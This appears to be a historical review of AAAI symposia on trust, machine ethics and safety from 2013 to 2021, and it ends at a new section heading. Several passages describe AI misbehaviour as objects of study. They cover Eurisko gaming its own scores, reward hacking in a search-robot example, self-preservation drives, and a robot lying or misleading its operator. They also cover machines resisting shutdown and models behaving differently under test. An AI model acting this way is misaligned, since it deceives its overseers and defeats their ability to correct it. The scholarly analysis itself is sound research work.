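# How themes moved across AAAI symposia on trust, machine ethics and safety, 2013–2021

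## What the AAAI symposia are and how their papers were published

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a scientific society for AI researchers. It runs a large annual conference and publishes a journal called *AI Magazine*. Each spring and fall, it also holds several small research meetings, called symposia, at a single site. In the 2010s, the spring series normally met at Stanford University in California and the fall series at a hotel in Arlington, Virginia. Each symposium has one topic and lasts about two and a half days.

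Most symposium topics have nothing to do with the safety or ethics of machines. But in nearly every year between 2013 and 2021, at least one symposium addressed what would make an autonomous machine, meaning one that acts without step-by-step instruction, acceptable to the people who depend on it. Organisers looked for the answer in the trust a person puts in the machine, the motives built into it, explicit ethics and human values, or mathematical proof that it behaves as specified. Finding out whether these answers replaced one another means working from the meetings' calls, papers and reports, and AAAI changed how it published the papers in 2018.

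### From proposal to meeting

Volunteers propose each symposium. For the spring 2018 series, AAAI asked for proposals of two to five pages by 15 June 2017. Each had to describe a topic, name an organising committee (preferably three or more people at different sites) and list possible participants who had already shown interest. An AAAI committee chose about eight proposals and replied around 1 July, and the successful proposers became the chairs. They wrote a call for participation, which AAAI published with a timetable. Papers were due to the organisers by 27 October, decisions by 27 November and final copy by 29 January, and the meeting was scheduled for 26–28 March 2018.

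Nine months therefore passed between proposal and meeting. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. If AAAI kept to a similar timetable for spring 2015, the chairs of those symposia had settled their topics by the summer of 2014. Proposals for a fall series are submitted in April of the same year, according to AAAI's fall 2017 call, so fall 2015 is the earliest series whose topics the Puerto Rico conference could have influenced.

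The groups meet in parallel. In spring 2013, AAAI limited each symposium to roughly 40–60 people and expected everyone to attend only one. Sessions filled Monday and Tuesday and ended at lunchtime on Wednesday, with a one-hour plenary on Tuesday evening for highlights from every group. Under that rule, two symposia on related subjects in the same week had mostly separate audiences. In March 2014, one group discussed trust in autonomous systems, another discussed safe motives for self-improving machines, and a third discussed formal verification. Meeting over the same three days is therefore only weak evidence that they influenced each other.

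AAAI's selection rules also affect what a list of topics can show. The spring 2018 call excludes subjects that already have a yearly conference or workshop, because the series exists to nurture emerging communities. It also spreads the places as widely as possible across the subfields of AI. A theme may therefore leave the symposia because it has succeeded elsewhere. AI ethics, for example, got its own AAAI-backed conference, AIES, in February 2018. Each season has only five to ten places, so one without a symposium on trust or ethics means little. *Reports on the 2013 AAAI Fall Symposium Series* (Burns, Gil and colleagues, 2014) lists five topics, none of them on trust, ethics or safety, for a series held four months before the crowded March of 2014.

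AAAI's stated aim for the symposia is to encourage "speculative work and work in progress, as well as completed work". Chairs select most participants from abstracts or statements of interest, and each committee sets its own standard of review. In the spring 2019 call, the organisers of a symposium on privacy promised double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. The organisers of Verification of Neural Networks promised to review new work to conference standards and to check papers already published elsewhere only lightly. In the spring 2021 call, the organisers of Implementing AI Ethics asked only for a one-to-two-page brief on the applicant's interest in the subject. A symposium paper is good evidence that someone took a question seriously, or tried a method, at a certain date, but much weaker evidence that the method works, unless the paper contains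 a proof or an experiment that the reader can check.

### Symposia and workshops

People often confuse the symposia with AAAI's workshops, which are part of its main annual conference, held in winter. AIhub's *Live coverage of #AAAI20* (2020) describes the 2020 conference as a six-day meeting in New York with a technical track, posters, tutorials, workshops and an exhibit. For the next year's conference, AAAI scheduled 26 workshops over two days in February 2021, most of them one day long. The symposia have their own dates, sites and selection committee, and AAAI advertises that they allow more time for discussion than a typical one-day workshop.

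A meeting's name does not reliably show whether it was a symposium or a workshop. AAAI (2017) lists a set of workshop papers called "AI, Ethics, and Society", while the Stanford symposium of March 2018 was called "AI and Society: Ethics, Safety and Trustworthiness in Intelligent Agents". Observational studies through social media were the subject of a symposium in spring 2016 and a workshop in 2017. The main conference also includes a "symposium" on teaching AI, EAAI, which appears in the 2017 programme described by AAAI (2017). *AI Magazine* filed the report by Burns and colleagues under "Workshop Reports". A citation that gives only "AAAI" and a year may therefore refer to either kind of meeting. For the years up to 2017, the report number is the surest way to tell them apart.

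### One numbered report per symposium

Through spring 2017 AAAI published the papers of each symposium as a technical report with its own number. SS-13-07 is the seventh report of the spring series of 2013; FS marks the fall series. Participants received the report electronically, and AAAI posted it in its digital library. These are the reports closest to the question of what makes an autonomous machine acceptable:

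| Season | Symposium | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2013 | Trust and Autonomous Systems | SS-13-07 |
| Spring 2014 | Formal Verification and Modeling in Human-Machine Systems | SS-14-02 |
| Spring 2014 | Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems and Self-Improvement | SS-14-03 |
| Spring 2014 | The Intersection of Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems | SS-14-04 |
| Spring 2015 | Foundations of Autonomy and Its (Cyber) Threats | SS-15-02 |
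| Fall 2015 | Deceptive and Counter-Deceptive Machines | FS-15-03 |
| Fall 2015 | Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems | FS-15-05 |
| Spring 2016 | AI and the Mitigation of Human Error | SS-16-01 |
| Spring 2016 | Ethical and Moral Considerations in Non-Human Agents | SS-16-04 |
| Fall 2016 | Cross-Disciplinary Challenges for Autonomous Systems | FS-16-03 |
| Spring 2017 | Artificial Intelligence for the Social Good | SS-17-01 |
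| Spring 2017 | Computational Context | SS-17-03 |

The report numbers follow the alphabetical order of the titles. AAAI numbered only the reports that existed, so symposia without one can be found only by comparing AAAI's programme with its catalogue. For spring 2013, AAAI lists eight symposia but seven reports, with none for the symposium on learning from multimedia. For spring 2014, AAAI's announcement in The Kurzweil Library's *AAAI 2014 Spring Symposium Series* (2013) lists eight symposia, but the catalogue has six reports. Applied Computational Game Theory has no report in 2014 or in 2015, when the programme lists eight symposia and the catalogue seven reports. That may explain a slip in *AI Magazine*, where *Reports on the 2015 AAAI Spring Symposium Series*, by Agarwal, Andrist and colleagues, mentions seven symposia and then lists eight. In fall 2016, one of the six symposia on the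 programme, on using AI to accelerate science, issued no report. In spring 2017, all eight symposia on the programme have reports in the catalogue. The symposia identified here as lacking reports all fall outside trust, ethics and safety, so the numbered series is close to complete for this subject.

AAAI began combining the separate reports before it stopped publishing them. The bookseller Menrva Books (2018) lists the five fall 2016 reports as one 360-page book, though each kept its own number. For spring 2018, AAAI (2018) put the papers from all seven symposia into a single online-only volume, SS-18.

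### Publication after spring 2018

In its call for proposals for the next series, in fall 2018, AAAI said it "will no longer be producing symposium technical reports" and left organisers free to publish elsewhere. AAAI gave no reason in the call. Proposals were due on 20 April 2018, less than a month after the spring meeting. Some accounts date the change slightly later. Robophilosophy's *AI and Society*, a post on a robot-ethics blog, dates it to 2019, which is correct only for the spring series.

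Many organisers used CEUR Workshop Proceedings, an open-access website for conference papers. *Reports of the AAAI 2019 Spring Symposium Series* (Baldini, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) collects the chairs' accounts of nine symposia. Five of the accounts mention a CEUR volume, either published or forthcoming. The other four, including the one for Verification of Neural Networks, mention no proceedings. That symposium's chairs describe tools, techniques and a plan for shared benchmarks, but a reader who wants the papers must look for them individually.

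The pandemic disrupted the calendar, so the season in a symposium's name is an unreliable guide to when it met in 2020 and 2021. AAAI (2020) called off the Stanford meeting scheduled for 23–25 March 2020. Two of its eight symposia planned to meet online that month, and the other six planned to join the fall series in November. By the fall, only four of those six remained in the joint programme (AAAI 2020), one of them already postponed again to March 2021, and AAAI had cut each series from two and a half days to two. The November meetings also went online, and the page for AI-HRI, a long-running symposium on human-robot interaction, directed participants to AAAI's official Zoom. The spring 2021 series, which AAAI moved online in advance, had ten topics, three of them combined with their 2020 meetings. For November 2021, AAAI's *Call for Participation* (2021) still gave the Arlington hotel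 as the venue, but a university events listing, STEAM Factory's *AAAI 2021 Fall Symposium Series*, described the series as virtual.

The second table covers the years of the single volume and the years after it. Its last column gives the organisers' plans for the papers, or another record of the meeting.

| Season | Symposium | Organisers | Papers or other record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2018 | AI and Society: Ethics, Safety and Trustworthiness in Intelligent Agents | Rossi, Venable, Walsh | SS-18 |
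| Spring 2018 | Artificial Intelligence for the Internet of Everything | Mittu, Sofge, Moskowitz, Russell, Lawless | SS-18; book planned |
| Spring 2019 | Verification of Neural Networks | Barrett, Lomuscio | Chairs' report |
| Spring 2019 | AI, Autonomous Machines, and Human Awareness | Lawless, Mittu, Sofge | Chairs' report; book planned |
| Fall 2019 | Human-Centered AI: Trustworthiness of AI Models and Data | Buettner, Waltinger (authors of the report) | Report online |
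| Spring 2020, moved to November | AI Welcomes Systems Engineering | Lawless, Mittu, Sofge, Shortell, McDermott | Book chapters planned |
| Spring 2020, moved to November | Towards Responsible AI in Surveillance, Media, and Security through Licensing | Contractor, Haines, McDuff, Hecht, Hines | Slides and a paper on the organisers' site |
| Fall 2020 | Trust and Explainability in AI for Human-Robot Interaction | AI-HRI group | Programme on the organisers' site |
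| Spring 2021 | Implementing AI Ethics | Dignum, Firth-Butterfield, Finlay, Greidinger, Nallur, Rao | Call for short briefs |
| Spring 2021 | Leveraging Systems Engineering to Realize Synergistic AI/ML Capabilities | Lawless, Mittu, Sofge, Shortell, McDermott, Llinas, Marble | Book chapters planned |
| Fall 2021 | Human Partnership with Medical AI | Doyle, Kelliher | Journal versions planned |

A topic can last in this series because the same few people keep proposing it. For example, W. F. Lawless of Paine College, with Ranjeev Mittu and Donald Sofge of the US Naval Research Laboratory, helped to organise a symposium every spring from 2018 to 2021. Lawless had also co-written the *AI Magazine* report on the spring 2015 symposia.

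The record up to spring 2018 is centralised and fairly even, with one publisher, one catalogue and papers from nearly every group. After that it is scattered over CEUR volumes, edited books, journals and organisers' own websites, such as RAIL's *AAAI Spring Symposium 2020*, which holds the slides of the licensing symposium. The chairs' reports also moved, and those on fall 2019 appeared online in Interactive AI Magazine's *Symposium Reports* (2020). A count of papers per theme across the whole period would therefore mostly measure the change in publishing. The calls for participation and the chairs' reports are a fairer basis for comparison because they exist from both before and after the change, but they are biased too. Calls record what organisers hoped to discuss, and chairs have little reason to report that their own meeting went badly.

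AAAI has since gone back to publishing. Its call for the spring 2025 series, which met near San Francisco airport, required organisers to give the "AAAI proceedings team" what it needed "for publishing". AAAI no longer listed a short review for *AI Magazine* among the organisers' duties. It scheduled the 2026 spring series for 7–9 April in Burlingame, California. Robophilosophy's *AAAI 2026 Spring Symposium Series* (2025) quotes the description of the format that AAAI used in 2018.

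## Human trust, self-improving agents and machine deception, 2013 to 2015

### Trust that fits the machine

The first of these meetings, Trust and Autonomous Systems, ran from 25 to 27 March 2013. In the *Preface* to its papers, the cochairs, Donald Sofge, Geert-Jan Kruijff and William Lawless, warned that trust means different things for different machines. Trust in an aircraft's flight control system may mean strict airworthiness criteria and a proof of stability. Someone working beside a humanoid robot needs it to read gestures and voice commands correctly. Passengers in a driverless car expect it to cope with a child running into the street as well as with ordinary traffic.

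The cochairs asked how trust between two people differs from trust between a person and a machine, or between two machines. They wanted to know whether measures of trust between people also apply to machines, and what validation procedures would lead a person to trust a machine. They also asked for algorithms that would let a machine decide how far to trust its operator.

The computer science bibliography dblp lists 17 papers from the meeting in *AAAI Spring Symposium 2013* (2013). In *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams*, Ososky, Schuster and colleagues (2013) argued that trust should match what a robot can do rather than be as high as possible. People who trust a robot too much rely on it for tasks it does badly, and people who trust it too little leave a useful robot idle. They recommended giving people an accurate understanding of the robot's abilities and limits, so that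 a robot that fails in predictable ways can still be a good teammate. This mattered at the time because the ground robots in a 2005 review they cite broke down after 6 to 20 hours.

Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to ability. For *Autonomous Agents and Human Interpersonal Trust*, Atkinson and Clark (2013) informally interviewed the developers of Robonaut, a robotic assistant for astronauts. The developers said that the astronauts had distrusted the robot until it wore a spacesuit. The suit did not make the robot safer or more competent, though the evidence that it increased trust is anecdotal.

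Gao, Clare and colleagues (2013) quantified the harm from misplaced trust in *Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust*. They reanalysed an experiment in simulated urban search and rescue, in which pairs of operators watched the cameras of 24 robots and marked victims on a map. A path-planning program steered the robots, but an operator could take manual control of any one of them. Each pair completed three 25-minute trials on the same building maps, with 34 victims in new positions each time.

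Operators spent more time on manual control in the later trials. In interviews, many said they could not trust the planner because it sent robots back to places they had already searched and left others unexplored. Gao and colleagues grouped 144 trials by how often the operators took control, and dropped seven in small, unusual groups. Operators who rarely took control found significantly fewer victims than the others. Those who took control most often did no better than the middle group and reported more time pressure. Operators chose how often to take control, so differences in skill or effort may explain part of the result.

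The researchers also built a simulation in which trust and performance affect each other. The simulated operator estimates the planner's capability, C, by dividing the rate at which the team is finding victims by the expected rate. The operator's trust, T, moves towards C with a delay that depends on a time constant, τ. In the simplest form, T changes at the rate (C − T)/τ. Lower trust leads to more manual control, which speeds up the search until the operator's workload passes about 70%. Beyond that point, each intervention helps less.

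Gao and colleagues varied only initial trust and τ, and matched the final number of victims found in each group to within 2.3%. The simulation was less accurate on how often operators took control, explaining 20% to 81% of the variation over time. For the group that rarely took control, the researchers set initial trust at 95% and τ at 5,400 seconds. A trial lasts only 1,500 seconds, so with the simple formula and a constant C, trust would move only about a quarter of the way to C and would depend heavily on the assumed starting level.

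The researchers also did not measure trust directly. They inferred it from the interviews and the use of manual control, but operators may have taken control more often in later trials because they had learned the building's layout. Gao and colleagues say that fitting one set of data is not enough to validate the model. The experiment gives stronger evidence that relying on a poor planner hurts performance than it does for the simulation's assumptions about how trust changes.

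In March 2014 Sofge and Lawless, with Alan Wagner and Jennifer Burke, chaired a follow-up on "robust intelligence", meaning the ability to cope with new and unpredictable conditions. Their account appears in *Reports of the 2014 AAAI Spring Symposium Series* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2014). The chairs expected people to place more trust in systems that learn and adapt. Satyandra Gupta, a program director at the US National Science Foundation, pointed out that researchers use machine learning to make systems more robust, but that military leaders tend to avoid machines that learn because they do not trust them.

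The leaders' caution is reasonable, although the report's only evidence of it is Gupta's observation. If a machine keeps learning after it is tested, the results may soon be out of date. The chairs suggested modelling a system's normal operation and letting it adapt only within those bounds. That would reduce what a commander has to take on trust, but it could also prevent adaptation in the unfamiliar situations where learning is most useful. A separate symposium that week, on formal verification, examined how to tell when a system has left its safe limits.

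Lawless and Sofge continued this line of work under new titles, from cyber threats in 2015 to systems engineering in 2021. The word "trust" disappeared from the titles, but from the start the organisers had been interested in how people and machines depend on each other. Their 2013 paper, according to dblp, was about "trust and interdependence" in controlling autonomous teams.

### Safe motives in self-improving machines

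Ososky and colleagues distinguished trust in a robot's ability from trust in its intentions, the belief that it will act for the team's benefit and not deceive its human partner. The operators in the search experiment doubted the planner's ability. Another symposium in March 2014, chaired by Mark Waser of the Digital Wisdom Institute, was about intentions, specifically how to give safe motives to a "seed AI", a system that would reach human-level intelligence by repeatedly improving itself.

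The call for papers *Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems & Self-Improvement* defined a "self" as a system with its own motives, extensive knowledge of itself and the ability to improve. A safe self would balance its interests against those of others, cooperate with its community and contribute to it. The call invited designs and excluded arguments about whether such a system would have conscious experience.

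Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, argued that a machine would need a self because existing programs have only the purposes people give them and break down when they meet something their designers did not foresee. A system with its own intentions could decide what to do next, but badly designed intentions could make it dangerous. Guilt and shame restrain people partly because nobody can switch them off, so Waser proposed giving the machine moral emotions that it cannot modify. Waser based the content of those emotions on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's definition of morality as what suppresses or regulates selfishness and makes cooperative social life possible.

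Waser's best evidence is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat described in a 1983 paper. It invented rules of thumb for making discoveries and scored each rule by its worth. One rule quickly reached 999, nearly the highest possible score, by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, including any safeguard Lenat might add, so he finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not change it.

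Protected code stopped the cheating in Eurisko, but it would restrain a much more capable system only if that system could not get around it. Waser also proposed scoring actions by their effect on other individuals' goals, such as survival and self-improvement, but did not build or test such a system. Researchers still disagree about how much human psychology a safe design needs. A later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that the aim should be systems that follow instructions safely and reject options for "rogue behavior", which leaves more room for error in their other motives.

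In *Stanford AAAI Talk*, invited speaker Steve Omohundro (2014) argued that self-improving systems will tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources, whatever those goals are. He proposed using limited systems that have been proven safe to design more powerful ones, one step at a time, but acknowledged that people could prove the properties of only a very limited class of systems.

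*Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle* (Dewey, 2014) addressed the problem that Eurisko illustrates. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns to choose those that bring the most reward, a number its designers arrange for it to receive. Dewey's principle is that as such systems become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that produce the intended behaviour becomes both more important and more difficult.

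The system searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected sum of its rewards, E[Σ rₜ]. The reward works if the policies that score highest on E[Σ rₜ] also score well on U, the value of the outcome to the designers. Suppose a search robot receives one point for each victim on the map. If it can only choose routes, it has few ways to earn points without finding victims. If it also marks the map, it can earn points by marking victims who are not there, and if it can edit the tally, it can add points without searching. Greater autonomy adds to the danger because fewer people are watching.

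Eurisko supports the claim that a system can exploit its own scoring, but it was a narrow program that needed only access to the scoring mechanism, so the case does not show that generality makes the problem worse. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found that even experts make mistakes when designing rewards for simple tasks. The experts often tuned a reward to suit one learning algorithm, and they judged each action separately although the algorithm maximises the total reward. Developers now often train a reward from people's judgements instead of writing it by hand. This helps with goals that are hard to specify, but the system may then learn to please its judges without doing what they want. There is therefore good evidence that reward design is difficult, but the claim that it gets harder as systems become more general rests mainly on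 the argument about the number of available actions.

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, attacked the best-known stories about badly chosen goals. In one, programmers tell a superintelligent machine to maximise human happiness, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. In another, a machine trained to value smiling faces fills the galaxy with tiny pictures of them. Loosemore argued that these machines are impossible because their descriptions contradict themselves:

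1. The machine is intelligent enough that nobody can stop it.
2. A machine that intelligent would know that its reasoning can fail, because its concepts are imprecise, its probabilities contain errors and it has to cut its searches short.
3. When the programmers object that the drip is plainly a mistake, the story requires the machine to ignore them and treat its conclusion as certain. Loosemore called this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
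4. No coherent intelligence could accept both its own fallibility and this doctrine.

Loosemore predicted that such a machine would detect the contradiction and redesign itself as a "swarm relaxation" system, in which many small elements adjust to one another and no single goal statement controls everything. According to Loosemore, the roughly seven billion human beings are all working examples of this design, and there are no working examples of the logic-based kind in the stories.

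The third step is weak because a machine can doubt its reasoning without doubting its goal. The programmers' protest is good evidence of what they meant, but it gives the machine a reason to stop only if its goal refers to what they meant, rather than to a measured quantity of happiness. Loosemore replied that designers could add code that checks each plan with the programmers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher whom Loosemore criticises, had objected that a machine might rewire the programmers' brains to secure their approval. Loosemore asked why a machine that must consult them before acting would rewire them first. That is a good answer if the rule is "ask before acting", but not if it is "maximise the programmers' approval". As in Dewey's problem, the outcome depends on exactly what the designers specify.

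A reader of the version Loosemore posted on the forum LessWrong raised a different objection, that the stories only illustrate a large class of failures and ruling out the drip does not rule out the rest. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later and longer version of the paper, predicts only that the machine would become "(probably) safer", whereas the earlier version predicted that it would make itself safe.

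Today's language models provide some evidence for each side. They are networks of many simple elements, closer to Loosemore's swarm than to a logic engine, and they usually interpret a request in context instead of following its literal wording to a disastrous result. But systems of this kind still learn to exploit flawed rewards, so the design does not remove the danger. The wider dispute continues in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), which argues that stories of machines seeking survival and resources reveal more about people than about language models.

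The participants in 2014 were more cautious about building a self than the title of their symposium suggests. Jain and colleagues report that most of them, "with notable exceptions", thought it was not yet feasible to attempt a complete, safe, self-improving entity, but all agreed that it was critically important to achieve one in good time. Waser (2019) took the idea to another AAAI symposium five years later in *A Collective Intelligence Research Platform for Cultivating Benevolent "Seed" Artificial Intelligences*.

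### Machines that mislead their operators

People can match their trust to a machine's abilities only if the machine gives them accurate information. The 2013 preface listed measures of deception among its topics, and Atkinson and Clark warned that designers could use social signals to manipulate people into trusting a machine. In November 2015, two fall symposia addressed the problem directly. Micah Clark, who had coauthored that warning, also helped write the report on one of them, Deceptive and Counter-Deceptive Machines.

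The other, Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems, was about machines that estimate their own limits. According to *The 2015 AAAI Fall Symposium Series Reports* (Ahmed, Bello and colleagues, 2016), its sessions covered whether a machine is competent for a task, whether it has enough information and how it should express its confidence. One proposed tool was Bayesian surprise, which measures how much new evidence changes the probabilities a system had assigned. A large change is a sign that the system's model of the situation may be wrong.

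The participants agreed that a machine's report of its confidence could be a useful shortcut to trust. They also asked whether a misleading report might sometimes help. For example, an inflated figure might persuade an overly suspicious operator to accept good advice. But an experiment cited by Ososky and colleagues suggests this could backfire. People whose diagnostic aid fell from 100% to 80% reliability rated it as less reliable than did people who had used an 80% reliable aid throughout.

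Chiaki Sakama, a computer scientist at Wakayama University, defined deception in "A Formal Account of Deception", a paper listed in AAAI's *Deceptive and Counter-Deceptive Machines*. Sakama used dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how announcements change what people believe. The paper distinguishes three ways to deceive (lying, bluffing and telling the truth) according to what the speaker believes about the statement.

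Suppose a search robot reports to its operator about room 12, where a victim is lying behind a desk. Let p be "room 12 is empty", and let B mean "the robot believes that". Here, the robot believes something if its stored map contains it.

- **Lying:** The map shows a victim in the room, so B(not p) holds. The robot reports p.
- **Bluffing:** The robot never entered the room and its map is blank, so neither B(p) nor B(not p) holds. It reports p anyway.
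- **Deceiving by telling the truth:** The robot's microphone has detected the victim, so B(not p) holds, but its camera has not. It reports, "The camera found no one in room 12." The statement is true, but the operator assumes that the camera would have seen anyone there and concludes p.

In all three cases the operator ends up with a false belief and sends the robot elsewhere. If the operator had not believed the lie, the robot would have lied without deceiving anyone. Sakama treats the intention to deceive as a further condition, which separates deliberate deception from a report that misleads by accident. A related paper, *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014), uses a logic that represents intentions as well as beliefs.

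Someone checking a robot's reports can expose the lie by comparing the report with the map, and the bluff by asking for sensor evidence. Neither check exposes the true but misleading report if it is applied only to the statement itself. To catch that, the checker has to know what the operator will infer from the report and what the robot left out.

The deception symposium closed with a panel on whether machines can deceive. The panel started from a new US Department of Defense manual on the law of war. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the manual treats autonomous systems as weapons, which cannot have obligations. The panel considered the argument that if deception always involves breaking a norm, a machine with no obligations cannot deceive, and only the people behind it can.

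The panellists disagreed sharply, and the organisers' report gives no resolution. The argument's first premise fits badly with the participants' apparent agreement that some deception in war and espionage is permissible and even desirable. A permissible deception breaks no norm, unless one adds that it breaks a general duty of honesty which war suspends. Sakama's definitions do not mention norms and require only beliefs, so a robot can deceive if its stored information counts as belief. The manual's position is easier to defend as an account of responsibility, in which people must answer for what the robot reports even if the report was deceptive.

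In 2026, developers and outside evaluators measure deception in deployed language models by giving them tasks with known answers and counting how often a model's report contradicts its logged actions or written reasoning. A low count is hard to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

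## Machine ethics and value alignment, 2016 to 2018

The November 2015 panel considered whether a machine can have obligations. AAAI had held a symposium on that kind of question in fall 2005, where computer scientists and philosophers discussed machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that follow or reason with moral principles. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen edited the papers as report FS-05-06.

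The participants already disagreed about where a machine's ethics should come from. Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello proposed deontic logic, which represents obligations and permissions, so that a robot could prove an action permissible before taking it. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed using statistics about common sense instead. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, distinguished implicit ethical agents, whose designers rule out bad behaviour in advance, from explicit ones, which work out for themselves what an ethical principle requires. A cash machine built to pay out the correct amount is an implicit agent. According to the encyclopedia article *Machine ethics*, a collection of essays with that title grew out of the symposium. The subject therefore already had a literature when it returned to the symposia in 2016.

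### Puerto Rico and its grants

From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) hosted about 80 AI researchers, company leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics in San Juan. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) records that the organisers excluded the media and barred anyone from repeating another participant's remarks without permission. Most of the evidence for the meeting's influence therefore comes from its guest list and from what FLI later published and funded.

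The guests included several people from earlier AAAI symposia. Moor and Wendell Wallach had taken part in the 2005 debate, and Daniel Dewey had written the 2014 paper on reward design. Tom Dietterich, then AAAI's president, sat on a panel. In *2015*, FLI's review of its year, Conn (2015) wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference. That may be true of the field as a whole, but FLI had an interest in saying so, and the symposium on safe motives had met ten months earlier.

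The conference produced an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". More than 70 researchers had signed by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and thousands signed later. The letter endorsed a longer document on research priorities, which Stuart Russell, Dewey and Max Tegmark published in *AI Magazine* at the end of the year. Besides economics, law and ethics, they set out four technical problems:

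- **Verification:** proving that a system meets its specification.
- **Validity:** making sure that a system which meets its specification does not behave badly anyway.
- **Security:** protecting the system from attackers.
- **Control:** keeping people able to correct the system after it starts running.

Elon Musk then gave FLI $10 million for grants. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reported that FLI chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, recommended a further $1,186,000 for the programme. Three of the projects studied how to learn people's preferences from their behaviour. This is one approach to value alignment, which means making a machine's goals and choices agree with human values. Other teams studied how machines could explain their decisions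 and how people could keep control of weapons.

### From the AAAI workshops to AIES

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, organised a workshop on AI and ethics at AAAI's main conference later in January 2015. Its papers were written too early for the Puerto Rico conference to have prompted them. One of them, "Corrigibility", by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky, addressed how to build a machine that does not resist correction. The aim in 2005 had been an explicit ethical agent, which needs sound moral judgement. A corrigible machine should let people stop it even when its judgement is wrong.

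Soares and colleagues considered a machine with a shutdown button and two scores, U_N for its normal task and U_S for shutting down. If the machine expects more from U_N, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it expects more from U_S, it has a reason to get the button pressed. One remedy is to add a bonus, b, whenever someone presses the button:

b = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed]

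If p is the probability of a press, the machine's expected score is

(1 − p) E[U_N | not pressed] + p (E[U_S | pressed] + b) = E[U_N | not pressed].

The probability p cancels, so the machine gains nothing by making a button press more or less likely. But it also gains nothing by keeping the button working, and it might build a helper without one. None of the designs that Soares and colleagues examined met all their requirements. Ryan Carey returned to the problem at the first AIES conference in 2018, with a paper on errors that can make a value-learning system ignore a shutdown command.

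FLI presented its grants programme to AAAI at the second workshop, in Phoenix on 13 February 2016. The schedule in Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) starts with submitted papers on ethics. After lunch, Tegmark and Richard Mallah of FLI introduced the programme, and 13 talks on safety followed. The speakers included the grant holders Francesca Rossi, Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell. The workshop's papers, edited by Sven Koenig, Walsh, Russell, Benjamin Kuipers and others, included Kuipers's *Human-Like Morality and Ethics for Robots* (2016).

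AIES kept the 2016 workshop's name, and many of the same people set it up. Its five-member steering committee included Rossi, Conitzer and Koenig, who had all been involved in the workshop. *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society Program Guide* (2018) lists FLI as one of six sponsors.

| Person | Link to FLI | AAAI workshop, February 2016 | Spring symposium | AIES 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
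| Francesca Rossi | Helped organise Puerto Rico; grant | Speaker | Cochair, 2018 | Programme chair; steering committee |
| Vincent Conitzer | Grant | Speaker | – | Steering committee; paper |
| Sven Koenig | – | Editor | – | Steering committee |
| Toby Walsh | Presented its letter on autonomous weapons | Editor; speaker | Cochair, 2018 | Programme committee |
| Huw Price | Attended Puerto Rico | – | – | Programme chair |
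| Benjamin Kuipers | – | Editor; speaker | Paper, 2016 | Programme committee; paper |
| Joanna Bryson | – | Speaker | Organising committee and paper, 2016 | – |
| Peter Asaro | Grant | – | Programme committee and paper, 2016 | – |

The table shows continuity of people and money from Puerto Rico to AIES, but not that AIES depended on FLI to exist. ACM SIGAI, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), gave a broader reason for the conference in its announcement: experts from many disciplines were needed to address concerns about value alignment, biased data, regulation and lost jobs.

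### The 2016 symposium had other roots

The case for FLI's influence is much weaker for the symposium Ethical and Moral Considerations in Non-Human Agents, held at Stanford in March 2016. Its chairs, Bipin Indurkhya of the Jagiellonian University in Cracow and Georgi Stojanov of the American University of Paris, came from cognitive science and creativity research. In their call for papers, published by AAAI, they wrote that machines need "a robust moral sense" that people would recognise as a working model of human morality. They invited papers on how moral norms evolve, on analogy and metaphor in moral reasoning, and on regulation. They mentioned South Korea's legal reforms and a campaign group on robot weapons, but not FLI or value alignment.

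Asaro, a member of the programme committee, had an FLI grant of $116,974 for work on autonomous agents that break laws or cause harm, according to Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk Hopes These Researchers Can Save Us from Superintelligent AI*. Asaro's symposium paper was about legal liability. Bryson and Kuipers spoke at both the February workshop and the March symposium. These links show that the two groups overlapped, but not that FLI gave the chairs their topic. The chairs wrote that "thought leaders in other fields" had brought moral worries about AI to public attention. They may have meant Musk and Stephen Hawking, whom the organisers of another symposium that week named. The Puerto Rico conference may have encouraged the chairs to propose the symposium, but this is conjecture.

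The group also continued separately from AIES. In November 2016, Indurkhya's university hosted the conference Machine Ethics and Machine Law. Its call, reproduced in ISPR Presence News' *Call* (2016), reused a sentence from the symposium's call almost word for word. *PROCEEDINGS MEML 2016* (2016) includes papers by Indurkhya, Oliver Bendel and Elizabeth Kinne, who had all written for the symposium.

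### Should anyone build a machine that is owed something?

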